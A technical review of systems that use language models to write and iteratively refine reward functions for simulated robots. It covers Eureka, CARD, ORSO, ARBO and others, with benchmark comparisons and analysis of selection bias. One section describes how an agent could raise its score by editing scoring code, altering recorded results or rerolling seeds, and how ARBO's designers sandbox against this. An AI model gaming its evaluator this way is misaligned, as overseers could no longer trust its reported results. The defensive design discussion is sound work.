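Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4 with two open models on simulated robot arm tasks, and GPT-4 did best on most of them. Code Llama, with 34 billion parameters, gave uneven results. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, did worse on tasks such as opening a drawer but came close to GPT-4 on pressing a button.

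The gap was much wider when Li and colleagues ran ARBO with five more recent models. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The fifth, MiniMax-Text-01, was not a reasoning model and gained almost nothing. On most tasks it used the whole budget without finding a reward that trained a successful policy or beat the reference reward.

Reasoning ability may explain some of the difference in performance, but not all of it, because Qwen3-32B is a reasoning model and also did poorly, especially on manipulation. Li and colleagues ran it compressed to 4 bits per weight, which may have hurt its performance. The comparison includes only one non-reasoning model, so the effect of reasoning is hard to separate from other differences between the models.

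ARBO also requires more of a model than Eureka does. For each candidate on the two-handed tasks, the model read about 177,000 tokens (word fragments) and wrote about 22,000, compared with about 3,900 read and 3,500 written by the same model using Eureka's method. A weak model may therefore fail to search files and use tools, even if it could write a decent reward from a single prompt.

Cardenoso and Caarls report that cheap models in their system produced rewards as good as or better than those from larger models. This is plausible when training is quick, because a search needs only one good candidate and cheap models can supply many. But each extra candidate needs a training run, and on tasks where that takes an hour or more, a better model is probably worth its higher price.

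## Training and scoring candidates in a loop

Testing whether a reward function teaches the robot anything requires a training run, because a quick test can show only whether the function runs. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in October 2023, uses up to 400 training runs on each task. Most later systems use a modified version of its procedure.

### The Eureka algorithm

One search repeats these steps:

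1. The generator (GPT-4 in the original experiments) writes 16 candidates from the same prompt.
2. Each candidate that runs trains one policy from scratch. The learning algorithm is PPO, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps.
3. The program computes the task score of each policy and picks the candidate with the highest one.
4. The program writes a text summary of how that candidate's training went, called the reward reflection.
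5. The generator reads the winning code and its reflection, then writes 16 revisions.

Each search runs for five rounds. Ma and colleagues run five separate searches per task, each from scratch, because a search whose best first-round candidate is poor may never find a good reward. With 16 candidates per round, that makes 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 training runs per task, or slightly fewer if some of the code fails to run.

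After the first round, the generator's prompt contains the original instructions, the latest winner and that winner's reflection, but nothing about the 15 losing candidates. The generator revises the latest winner even if an earlier round produced a better one. The program stores the best candidate so far separately and returns it at the end, so a bad round wastes training time but cannot lose the best reward found so far.

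One search of 80 training runs took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, so the five searches for a task took less than five days. This is practical because the tasks train quickly in IsaacGym. If each run took an hour and the machine could handle only one at a time, the 400 runs would take almost 17 days.

### Reward reflection

A final score is enough to identify the best candidate, but not to work out what the generator should change. If a simulated humanoid that should run as fast as possible scores 3.79, the reward's speed term might be too weak, its posture term might have no effect, or an energy penalty might discourage long strides. Each problem needs a different fix. Reading the reward code isn't enough to find the cause either, because the result also depends on the training settings.

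The reward reflection therefore lists the value of every named term at ten points during training, together with the task score and the length of the attempts. It also gives the highest, lowest and average value of each. Ma and colleagues print a real example for the running humanoid. The reward was exp(v) + exp(h), where v is forward speed and h is the height of the torso. Four of the ten points looked like this:

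| | Point 1 | Point 4 | Point 7 | Point 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Task score | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
| Steps per attempt | 32 | 124 | 135 | 136 |

The prompt includes advice on reading these numbers. If the success rate stays near zero, the generator should rewrite the whole reward. If a term barely changes, the generator should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the others, the generator should rescale the larger term. Here the posture term barely changes, and the speed term ends up about 60 times larger.

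GPT-4 identified the flat posture term, changed the reward to exp(v/5) + exp(h/10), and added a penalty for energy use. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Dividing the height by 10 made the posture term even flatter, but the speed term flattened much more. At a speed of about 5.3, the reward's slope with respect to speed fell from 204 to 0.58, and its slope with respect to height fell from 3.3 to 0.11, so height counts about 12 times as much relative to speed as it did before. The last row of the table shows attempts ending after 136 steps, which probably means that the humanoid kept falling over, but GPT-4 did not comment on it.

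The other printed example is less convincing. A robot hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations, and its reward had a single term for matching the target. That term stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 for nearly all of training, while the number of consecutive successes rose from 0 to about 9. The flat term was harmless, probably because a new target appeared whenever the hand reached the old one. GPT-4 sensibly kept the term and added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 5 radians per second. The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

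Like the spinning penalty in the earlier hand example, the new penalty almost vanishes at high speeds, so it can hardly explain the rise. Much of the improvement could be luck, because 10.43 was the best score in a batch of 16 candidates, each trained once.

### Results on 29 simulated tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine were standard IsaacGym tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to turning a cube in one hand, and the other 20 involved a pair of robot hands. They mainly compared Eureka's rewards with the expert rewards that came with the benchmarks. For each reward, they trained five policies, took each policy's best task score across ten checkpoints, and averaged the five scores.

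According to the paper's summary, Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, since in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones (24 of 29, or 83%). Ties are likely on the easiest tasks. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, all the reward-writing methods compared on a similar pole-balancing task reached the maximum score.

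Eureka can also start from an existing reward. On several two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues replaced the first round with the expert's reward and let the generator revise it. The revised reward beat both the expert's reward and the one Eureka had written from scratch on every task they tried. They suggest that people are good at choosing which variables belong in a reward but less good at combining them.

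The best-known demonstration is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. The training used a curriculum, in which a policy learns an easier task before the real one. Eureka first produced a reward for turning the pen to random target orientations, and a policy learned to do that. The same policy then continued training with the same reward on a fixed sequence of targets that made up one full spin, and it learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row. Policies trained on only one of the two stages could not complete a single cycle. Ma and colleagues also trained policies to spin the pen around other axes.

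All three policies in this comparison used the Eureka reward, so the comparison shows that the curriculum was necessary but not that an expert's reward would have failed. The pen spinning took place only in simulation, though a successor called DrEureka later extended the method to physical robots.

### How much feedback and iteration help

To test whether reward reflection matters, Ma and colleagues removed everything from it except the task score. The average normalised score on the nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%, and it fell more for robots with more joints to control. This figure averages over the five restarts, whereas the paper's other results use the best restart, so someone who runs all five searches and keeps the best reward might lose less.

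*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested a similar choice in 2026 with a much newer generator, Claude Opus 5, and found no clear benefit from feedback on individual terms. Its nine tasks involved robot arms and simple simulated bodies, not the humanoids and hands on which Eureka had lost the most. A newer model may also infer from the code what GPT-4 had to be given, although the study did not compare generators. Summarising the feedback clearly helped. Showing the generator four turns of history also helped, which suggests that Eureka's short memory was a weakness.

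The value of iteration is hard to judge from the best score so far. That score can never go down, and it would rise even if feedback had no effect on the generator, because each round adds 16 more tries. Ma and colleagues controlled for this by comparing two rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 32. They found that two rounds did better on both groups of tasks and concluded that generating more candidates in the first round cannot replace iteration.

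Later results only partly support that conclusion. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks and varied how a fixed number of candidates was divided into rounds. With 16 candidates, the division made little difference on seven tasks. A single round did worst on the other three, which were among the harder tasks and included inserting a peg and opening a drawer. But with 80 candidates, a single round did about as well as five rounds of 16. According to the paper, later rounds bring only small gains because the generator mostly adjusts numbers and rarely changes the structure of the reward.

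Narin (2024), in *Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models*, reran Eureka on two tasks with one consumer graphics card. For a running humanoid, a single round of 32 candidates scored 5.33 and five rounds of 8 scored 4.21. For the simulated ant, the single round scored 1.76 and the five rounds scored 3.68. Each result apparently comes from one search, so either difference could be luck.

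Iterating is probably worth the extra time when none of the first candidates solves the task. When some come close, one large round is a reasonable alternative, and it finishes sooner if there are enough processors to train all the policies at once.

### How the rewards differ from human ones

Ma and colleagues also checked whether Eureka was just reproducing rewards that GPT-4 might have seen. For every training step on the nine standard tasks, they computed both the Eureka reward and the expert's reward, then measured the correlation between the two. Most of the Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the expert's, especially on harder tasks, and still led to better scores. A few correlated negatively. Ma and colleagues took this as evidence that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design.

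A low correlation can exaggerate the difference between two rewards, though, because potential-based shaping changes the rewards without changing the best policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used EPIC distance, which removes such shaping before comparing rewards. A distance of 0 means that the same policies are best under both rewards. On the robot-arm tasks, Eureka's rewards were about 0.2 away from the benchmark's own, while random rewards were 0.65 away. Eureka's rewards did not get closer in later rounds, and closer rewards did not score better overall. These tasks were different from Eureka's original ones, but the result suggests that a reward can look quite unlike an expert's and still encode a similar goal.

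One of the negatively correlated examples looks more like a lucky mistake than a new principle. It rewards a hand for turning an object, and its normalised score was 1.45. The code measures how well the object's orientation matches the target with a number d between −1 and 1, then takes the smaller of d and 1 − d. According to a comment in the code, this keeps the value between 0 and 1, but the value can range from −1 to 0.5.

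As a result, the rotation term is 1.0 both when the object matches the target (d = 1) and when it is half a turn away (d = 0). The term is highest, at 1.65, when d = −1, which happens to be a perfect match too because the simulator has two ways of writing every orientation. The hand can therefore earn the most by turning the object to the target in one particular direction. Eureka kept this reward because the task score measures the policy's behavior rather than whether the code makes sense.

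### Is this human-level reward design?

The paper's title calls Eureka's rewards "human-level". The researchers who designed the benchmark tasks wrote the human rewards, and Ma and colleagues treat these as expert work. But benchmark designers may only need a reward that makes the task learnable, and some of the human rewards, such as the kettle reward with its 11% success rate, barely did that.

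The comparison would be fairer if the experts' rewards had received a similar amount of tuning. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, warns that default settings are not always a fair baseline. A computer could have used 400 training runs to adjust the weights in each expert reward, much as Faust and colleagues did before language models were used to design rewards. Eureka's comparisons did not include that test. The experiment that started from expert rewards suggests that many of them could be improved.

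The training settings gave the experts' rewards an advantage. The experts who built the benchmark had tuned PPO to work well with their own rewards, and Ma and colleagues used those settings unchanged. Some of Eureka's rewards might have done even better with settings tuned for them.

Scoring each policy at its best checkpoint probably helped Eureka slightly. All methods followed this rule, but it favours unstable training. For example, if two policies both average 50 over ten checkpoints, with independent variation and standard deviations of 2 and 10, their best checkpoints will score about 53 and 65. Ma and colleagues report that training was less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the experts'. *RF-Agent* uses the same scoring rule, so the issue affects newer comparisons too.

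Eureka also had an advantage because it chose its rewards using the same task score that the paper reports. An expert may also have wanted smooth or safe movement, which earns no credit when the score is forward speed. The evidence supports only the claim that, given a reliable task score and 400 training runs, a language model can usually match or beat the reward that came with a benchmark, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

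### Selection bias from noisy training runs

Eureka gives each candidate a single training run. Scores vary with the random seed, so which candidate wins a round depends on both its quality and luck.

Suppose all 16 candidates are equally good. Each would average 60% success over many seeds, but single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a formula for how far above average the highest of n such results will be, measured in standard deviations:

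E = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ is the bell curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single result falls below x. For n = 16, E is about 1.77, so the bias is about 1.77 × 5 = 8.8 points. The winner appears to succeed about 69% of the time, although its true rate is 60%. The bias grows to about 12 points for the best of 80 candidates and 15 points for the best of 400.

Real candidates are not equally good, which reduces the problem. If their true success rates also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation τ, and the seed noise has standard deviation σ, the best of 16 looks better than it is by

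1.77 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With 5 points of seed noise, this gives:

| Spread in true quality (τ) | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Real lead | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 5 points | 12.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 10 points | 19.7 | 15.8 | 3.9 |
| 20 points | 36.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 |

The first round of a search often contains both useless and good rewards, so the winner is probably a sound choice. The bias is likely to be worse in later rounds, when all 16 candidates are small edits of the same code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) suggests working on the rewards if they cause most of the variation, and making training more stable if most of it comes from training noise.

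Choosing a reward from single training runs also favours rewards with erratic results. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of agents that play Atari games, warns that choosing by maximum score tends to pick models with high variance over those with a high average. Suppose one reward always leads to 60% success, while eight others average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If each is trained once, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the eight scores above 60%.

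Retraining with the winning reward on new seeds and discarding its original score corrects the inflation. Luck in the original run doesn't affect the new runs, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the reward's expected score. In the example with 16 equal candidates, five new runs would average around 60%, with a standard error of 2.2 points.

Ma and colleagues retrained their final rewards five times, so the published results are not simply the inflated scores from the search. A smaller bias could remain if they retrained the winner of each restart and reported the best of the five averages. This would add about 2.6 points with the same seed noise.

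The drop in scores on retraining varies a lot. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) searched for good training settings and tested the winners on new seeds. On Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-part pendulum, the best settings did more than four times worse on the new seeds than in the search. The drop was much smaller in *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which used a language model to evolve learning algorithms. When retrained, its winning algorithms scored lower on seven of nine tasks, by at most 0.071, and higher on the other two.

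Three or five new seeds may still be too few if a policy tends to either succeed or fail completely. On one task in *RLDISCOVER*, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the same algorithm scored −178.6 on three seeds and −144.9 on ten. The three-seed sample happened to include two failures.

Retraining the winner corrects its score but doesn't help if the search has picked the wrong reward. More seeds per candidate would make the choice more reliable, and *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the bias approaches zero as the number of seeds grows. But using five seeds for every candidate would increase Eureka's 400 training runs to 2,000. Another option is to retrain only the top four candidates on five seeds each, choose the one with the best average, and train it on five more seeds for the reported score. This adds 25 runs,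 or about 6%.

Retraining with new seeds also doesn't show how much luck affected the search. *MLREF* runs three complete searches for each task and keeps the best reward before retraining it, and Eureka keeps the best of five. Someone who runs only one search should expect a worse result than either paper reports. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* averages over five or ten independent searches per task, which gives a more realistic estimate of what a single search achieves.

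## Getting good rewards from fewer training runs

Each round of a Eureka search trains up to 16 policies and builds on only one of them, so about 75 of the search's 80 training runs add nothing to the next prompt. Later systems try to waste fewer runs. Some reject weak reward functions before training or stop their training runs early. Others give the language model more information about past runs to help it write fewer weak reward functions.

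### Screening candidates before training

Writing a candidate reward function takes far less compute than training a policy with it, so a quick test that rejects most of the bad ones lets the generator write many more. In the earlier example, 3% of samples were good, and 16 training runs had a 39% chance of including a good one. If the generator writes 64 candidates and a filter picks 16 of them while keeping 80% of the good ones, the chance rises to 79%. A filter that picks at random leaves it at about 39%. A filter's usefulness therefore depends on how well it predicts training results, and checking its predictions requires training runs.

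*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that uses recordings from earlier training to screen new rewards. CARD trains a policy with the language model's first reward and stores some of the successful and failed attempts. When the model revises the reward, CARD calculates the score each stored attempt would have received under the new code. It starts another training run only if successes score higher than failures in more than 80% of the comparisons. Otherwise it skips the training and gives the model the comparison results.

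CARD compares average reward per step because attempts often end as soon as they succeed, which makes successes shorter. But training maximises total reward. Suppose a success lasts 50 steps at 0.8 per step, and a failure lasts 200 steps at 0.5. The failure earns a total of 100, against 40 for the success, despite its lower average. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the gap narrows to 43 against 32, but the failure still earns more. This reward function would pass CARD's test but could still teach the robot to stall.

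The test also can't show whether a reward is easy to learn from. The plain success signal would pass it perfectly, but policies usually can't learn from that signal. The test needs at least one stored success, so it doesn't help with a task that no policy has solved. The stored attempts contain only behaviour that earlier rewards produced, so the test can miss a loophole that the new reward opens.

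Sun and colleagues tested CARD on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, with two revisions per task. Its rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 10 tasks, and it used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. With only two revisions, though, the filter can save at most two training runs, and most of the saving comes from writing one candidate at a time. A third revision helped on two of the harder tasks but made the policy considerably worse at turning a faucet and at pressing a handle from the side, so earlier versions are worth keeping.

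Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, added short training runs between the cheap check and the full training. Their simulated robot has to cross a 12-metre-square area among up to 20 pedestrians. The search keeps eight candidates and works in three stages:

1. For each of 100 stored scenarios, a program ranks ten recorded paths by simple rules: reaching the goal matters most, then progress, then avoiding collisions. It also ranks them by the reward they would earn under the candidate. Candidates score higher when the two rankings agree. The language model revises the candidates over ten generations, each of which takes minutes on an ordinary processor.
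2. A small policy trains for 8,000 steps with each candidate, and the model revises the reward after seeing the results. This repeats for 16 rounds.
3. A full policy trains for 10 million steps with each candidate, for three rounds.

The 128 short runs take about 1 million steps in total, a tenth of one full run. The last stage takes 24 full runs, or 240 million steps. All eight candidates in the procedure go through full training, although Zhao and colleagues say that only a small subset does.

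With unpredictable pedestrians, the policy reached its goal in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 91.4% for a policy trained with CARD's reward, 89.4% with a hand-written one and 86.7% with Eureka's. The reward search took 9.2 GPU hours, and CARD's took 36. The compute-heavy last stage raised the success rate only slightly, from 92.9% after the short runs to 93.2%. It cut collisions from 5.9% to 4.5%, but timeouts rose from 1.4% to 2.3%. A designer with little computing power could probably stop after the short runs and train one full policy.

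None of this proves that short runs pick out the right candidates. Zhao and colleagues support that assumption by showing that scores have similar distributions in the second and third stages, but the distributions would also look alike if the best candidates in one stage were the worst in the next. A more direct test, before relying on short runs, would be to train five or ten candidates in both short and full runs and compare the rankings.

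### Dividing training time among candidates

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adjusts how much training each candidate reward function gets while training is under way. It divides a normal training run into 100 slices. After each slice, it measures the policy's task score and chooses which candidate gets the next one. A paused policy keeps what it has learned and can resume later. Choosing the next candidate is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best slot machine without spending too much on the others.

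The rule that worked best, regret balancing, adds up how far each candidate has fallen short of the best one and divides training so that these totals stay roughly equal. If one candidate falls short by 0.5 per slice of training and another by 0.1, the first gets about one slice for every five that go to the second. Weak candidates still get a little training, in case they improve.

Zhang and colleagues compared ORSO with training every candidate for the full time, on tasks from pole balancing to turning an object in one hand. With a budget equal to 15 full training runs, ORSO's task scores were 56% higher on average. They estimated that ORSO on one graphics processor reached the experts' level about as fast as full training did on eight. They did not test a parallel version of ORSO, so someone who has eight processors may save electricity but not time.

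The risk is that a reward whose policy improves slowly at first would have produced the best policy in the end. The mathematical guarantee for regret balancing doesn't cover that case because it assumes that one candidate stays ahead throughout training. In a test with 48 and 96 candidates for the simulated ant, rules that committed early did not beat the expert's reward on average, while regret balancing reliably found a good reward. ORSO is a sensible choice when partly trained policies already differ in score, as policies for walking robots often do. It will help less if every policy scores zero for most of its training.

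*LaRes* needs less simulation because all the candidate reward functions share one store of experience. Each candidate is code, so *LaRes* can use it to recalculate the reward for every stored step. This suits learning algorithms that reuse old data. PPO, which most of the systems here use, learns mainly from fresh data and would benefit much less.

### Using more of the search history

Eureka revises only the latest winning reward function, while *REvolve* (2024) keeps a population of them. GPT-4 creates new ones by changing one parent (mutation) or combining two (crossover), and selection favours those with higher scores. This is close to the genetic programming of 2010, except that a language model can use the meanings of the variables. REvolve can also take its scores from people who compare the trained policies. According to conference slides by Hazra and Sygkounas (2025), it turns those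 comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

*RF-Agent* arranges past rewards in a tree, where each reward is a child of the one it revises. To decide which to revise next, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

U = (Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ [ √(2 ln(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v ]

Q reflects the scores of a reward and its descendants, and N is the number of visits. The square root is larger for rewards that the search has rarely visited. The last term, v, is the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

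Suppose a parent with 11 visits has three children, and v is the same for all of them and can be left out:

| Child | Q | Visits | U at λ = 0.4 | U at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 8 | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| B | 0.50 | 2 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

Early in the search, at λ = 0.4, the program picks B, which scores a little lower than A but has been visited far less often. Later, at λ = 0.1, it picks A. It doesn't pick C in either case, because a low visit count can't make up for such a low score.

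Once the program has picked a reward, *RF-Agent* uses five kinds of prompt to have the model revise it: change the structure, change the weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reason about the sequence of revisions that led to this reward, or write a structurally different reward.

A reward can also have the right terms and the wrong numbers, like the walking reward that favoured standing still. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore built a system called R* (also the symbol for the best reward in the reward design problem), which evolves the reward's structure and tunes its parameters in separate steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Design Process* (2025) similarly uses the language model for the logic and Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search method, for the numbers. Separate tuning is most useful when the reward reflection shows that one term far outweighs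 the others.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles, each with its own prompt. The Explorer sees two good rewards and must write a different one. The Guardian makes the best reward more stable, for example by rescaling its terms. The Evolver merges two good rewards. All three draw on a pool of the five best rewards so far. The first round has no roles. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round, eight in the third, four in the fourth and none in the fifth.

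On a task where a hand turns an object, the Explorer's rewards averaged a score of 4.9, while the Guardian's averaged 18.8. But results got worse when Chang and colleagues removed any of the roles, including the Explorer. With 16 rewards in the pool instead of five, the ant's speed fell from 7.26 to 3.84, probably because the program chose some of the parents at random and more of them were weak.

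### An agent that reads the whole record

All of these systems use a fixed rule to choose which past results go into the language model's prompt. Li and colleagues found that in tree searches on seven two-handed tasks, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best score nor appeared in a later prompt, so the model could not learn from those failures.

Their own system, ARBO, gives the language model the full record and lets it choose what to read. The model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands, search files and write code over many steps. In a typical round, it looks through past scores, checks how each term of the best reward changed during training, reads the error message from a failed candidate, and writes a new batch of candidates. It also keeps a file of notes on what may have gone wrong and what to try next.

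The agent follows a simple schedule for when to stop refining and try something new, because Li and colleagues expected it to spend too long on its best reward if left alone. It explores for the first five rounds, then refines the best reward. If 20 rounds in a row bring no improvement, it explores again for up to five rounds.

### Six methods on ten two-handed tasks

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other methods on ten tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands. Every method used the same language model (MiniMax-M2.7), the same training settings and a budget of 128 candidates per task. One of the five, ShinkaEvolve, is a general system for evolving programs and was not built for rewards. The table shows the average success rate over all ten tasks and the results on the five where the methods differed most:

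| Method | Average | Closing a door | Stacking blocks | Grasping and placing | Underarm catch | Side-by-side catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBO | 0.918 | 1.000 | 0.812 | 0.984 | 0.849 | 0.603 |
| Eureka | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.529 | 0.527 | 0.676 | 0.558 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 | 0.775 | 0.917 | 0.330 | 0.753 | 0.541 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 | 0.484 | 0.170 | 0.366 | 0.819 | 0.560 |
| REvolve | 0.655 | 0.606 | 0.323 | 0.510 | 0.298 | 0.372 |
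| R* | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.339 | 0.850 | 0.000 |

ARBO came first on seven tasks and second on the other three. Li and colleagues report a 29.9% improvement over the average of the five other methods. The improvement over Eureka alone is 16%, and nearly 60% of that comes from two tasks, block stacking and grasp-and-place.

ARBO also needed fewer candidates. After 64, its average was higher than any other method's final average on easy, medium and hard tasks alike. Training and scoring a candidate took about an hour on average, so stopping at 64 would save roughly 64 hours of training per task. But the agent would read about 11 million tokens, compared with half a million for a full Eureka search. The extra tokens are worthwhile when training is slow, but not when a policy trains in minutes.

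The more surprising result is Eureka's second place. The simple loop from 2023 beat three systems that researchers had built to improve on it.

### Why the rankings disagree

The papers introducing those systems report the opposite. *RF-Agent* reports higher scores than Eureka, and the abstracts of *REvolve* and R* describe gains over strong baselines. Researchers usually rank their own method first, so comparisons by other groups are more informative, but they disagree too. When Chang and colleagues tested baselines for R2E on six standard tasks, the average human-normalised scores were 1.46 for Eureka, 1.85 for REvolve and 2.15 for RF-Agent.

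Much of the disagreement comes from a few tasks. Chang and colleagues' six include the cabinet task, which inflates the normalised averages here too. Without it, the averages calculated from their task scores are 1.13 for Eureka, 1.19 for REvolve and 1.26 for RF-Agent. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps become small. (REvolve's six task scores average 1.97, not the 1.85 given in the paper.) In Li and colleagues' comparison, closing a door and stacking blocks account for almost all of Eureka's lead over RF-Agent. On the other eight tasks, Eureka averages 0.803 and RF-Agent 0.802.

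The language model matters about as much as the search method. In Chang and colleagues' main comparison, which used Qwen3-Max, Eureka scored 4.93 at turning an object with a five-fingered hand, while RF-Agent scored 7.97 and REvolve 8.16. With GPT-5.4, Eureka scored 7.90, and R2E's lead over it shrank from 4.03 to 1.73.

Li and colleagues may also have helped Eureka by changing its batch size. They generated four candidates at a time, so 128 candidates allowed 32 rounds of revision, whereas the original Eureka has five rounds of 16. In Chang and colleagues' tests of R2E, 40 candidates over five rounds did better than 48 over three on all three tasks, which suggests that extra rounds help. RF-Agent generated eight candidates each time it picked a reward to revise. That allowed at most 16 picks in a search, which is few for an upper-confidence rule.

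Two of the other methods differed from their original versions. Li and colleagues rebuilt R* from its paper because it has no public code, and they ran REvolve without human feedback, one of its main features. Chang and colleagues also ran REvolve without human feedback.

Luck could explain some of the rest. Each of Li and colleagues' figures appears to come from a single search and is the best score among up to 128 candidates, all trained on the same random seed. R*'s score of zero on the side-by-side catch could be the result of one unlucky search. Chang and colleagues report that none of their baselines made meaningful progress on that catch, yet Eureka and RF-Agent both reached about 56% in Li and colleagues' test.

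These results don't establish whether any of the scripted successors is better or worse than Eureka. Eureka's loop with small batches is a reasonable starting point because it is the simplest. Keeping a few of the best rewards from all rounds, instead of only the latest winner, is an easy addition. ARBO's lead is larger and more consistent than the differences among the others, but only its developers have measured it.

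### Where the advantage shrinks

ARBO's lead was smaller or absent on some other kinds of task. Li and colleagues gave each method 72 candidates on four locomotion tasks, in which a four-legged and a two-legged robot had to follow commanded speeds on flat and rough ground. ARBO led early, but the other methods had closed most of the gap by the end. On four traffic-light tasks, all the methods finished at nearly the same level, and ARBO's final gain was about 5% below the average of the others. But on a power-grid task, its gain was 2.9 times the average.

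Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to how much feedback each task gives. The traffic simulator reports delays at every step, so one can tell whether almost any sensible revision helped. In the power-grid task, the score depends on whether the grid survives for weeks, and most of the other methods never completed a single scenario. Reading the details of failed runs is more valuable when the score alone gives so little information. This explanation is plausible, but the four kinds of task differ in many other ways.

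Li and colleagues tested ARBO's parts by removing them one at a time on one task of each kind. Hiding the record of past results hurt performance more on every task than deleting the agent's notes. They also replaced the whole system with a stock coding agent, Codex, using the same language model and the same number of candidates. Codex did as well as ARBO on the traffic task but lost most of the gain on the power grid. A version of ARBO that never explored also lost most of the gain on the power grid, which suggests that the schedule matters most on hard tasks. For a task with frequent feedback, an ordinary coding agent and a script that runs the training may be enough.

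### Keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands could raise its score without writing a better reward by editing the scoring code, changing the recorded results, or retraining with the same reward until it got a lucky seed. Li and colleagues tell the agent that it may not edit the task score, but they don't rely on that instruction alone.

The agent works in its own folder, where the simulator's code is read-only. When it has finished a batch, it commits the reward files and stops. A separate program, which none of the agent's tools can start, then trains the policies, scores them and adds the results to the record. If the agent submits the same code twice, the program counts it against the training budget again but doesn't retrain, so resubmitting a reward can't raise its score by chance.

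This separation also makes the comparison between methods fairer, because the same scorer evaluates the rewards from all six under the same rules. The reward code still needs a sandbox, since it runs alongside the simulator.

The separation also does not help if the score is flawed, because a reward can produce high scores through the flaw without any tampering. The agent would probably not notice, because its record consists of scores, training curves and error messages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can score well while making the robot move unnaturally, and that a text record would not show this.

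## Diagnosing reward functions that fail

A search usually discards a candidate reward function that scores badly. Repairing one requires finding out why it failed, and the training logs often narrow down the cause. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises logging measures of actual task performance separately from the training reward.

Comparing the reward curve with the true success curve helps separate some causes of failure. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which studies rewards from a video model, treats high reward with low true success as reward hacking. When both are low, it concludes that the reward was too flat or noisy to learn from. Many systems also record the value of each reward term for the reward reflection, and these values help locate the faulty line in the reward function.

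| In the logs | Likely cause | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, task score stays low, attempts run to the time limit | A repeated bonus pays more than finishing | Pay the bonus once |
| A term rises but the thing it should measure does not | A misread variable | Check the variable against a known motion |
| Reward and task score both stay near zero | Terms too weak, or paid only after a step the robot never manages | Enlarge the term or reward an earlier step |
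| Terms move in opposite directions and the total stays flat | Terms that cancel | Shrink the penalty or separate the terms |

### Bonuses that pay more than finishing

Suppose a robot has to pick up a key and open a door. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. To guide the robot, the reward function adds 0.2 for every step on which it holds the key. Holding the key for 100 steps gives 100 × 0.2 = 20, while opening the door after ten steps gives only 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3, so the best policy is to pick up the key and never use it. Discounting doesn't fix this, since at γ = 0.99 the 100 steps still give about 12.7.

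With 90 steps left, opening the door is better only if the per-step bonus is below 1/90, or about 0.011. Giving the bonus once, when the robot picks up the key, is safer than looking for a small enough per-step bonus.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* calls this mistake reward flooding and found it repeatedly in generated code for small grid-world puzzles. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. A more sensible-looking function gave 0.2 once for picking up a key and 0.25 once for opening a door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. After 25 steps, the agent had received as much reward for holding the key as it would for opening the door.

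People make the same mistake when they design reward functions. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment that rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

A large enough reward for finishing can also outweigh the bonuses. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, set it to

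10 × T × max(sum of the current bonuses, 1)

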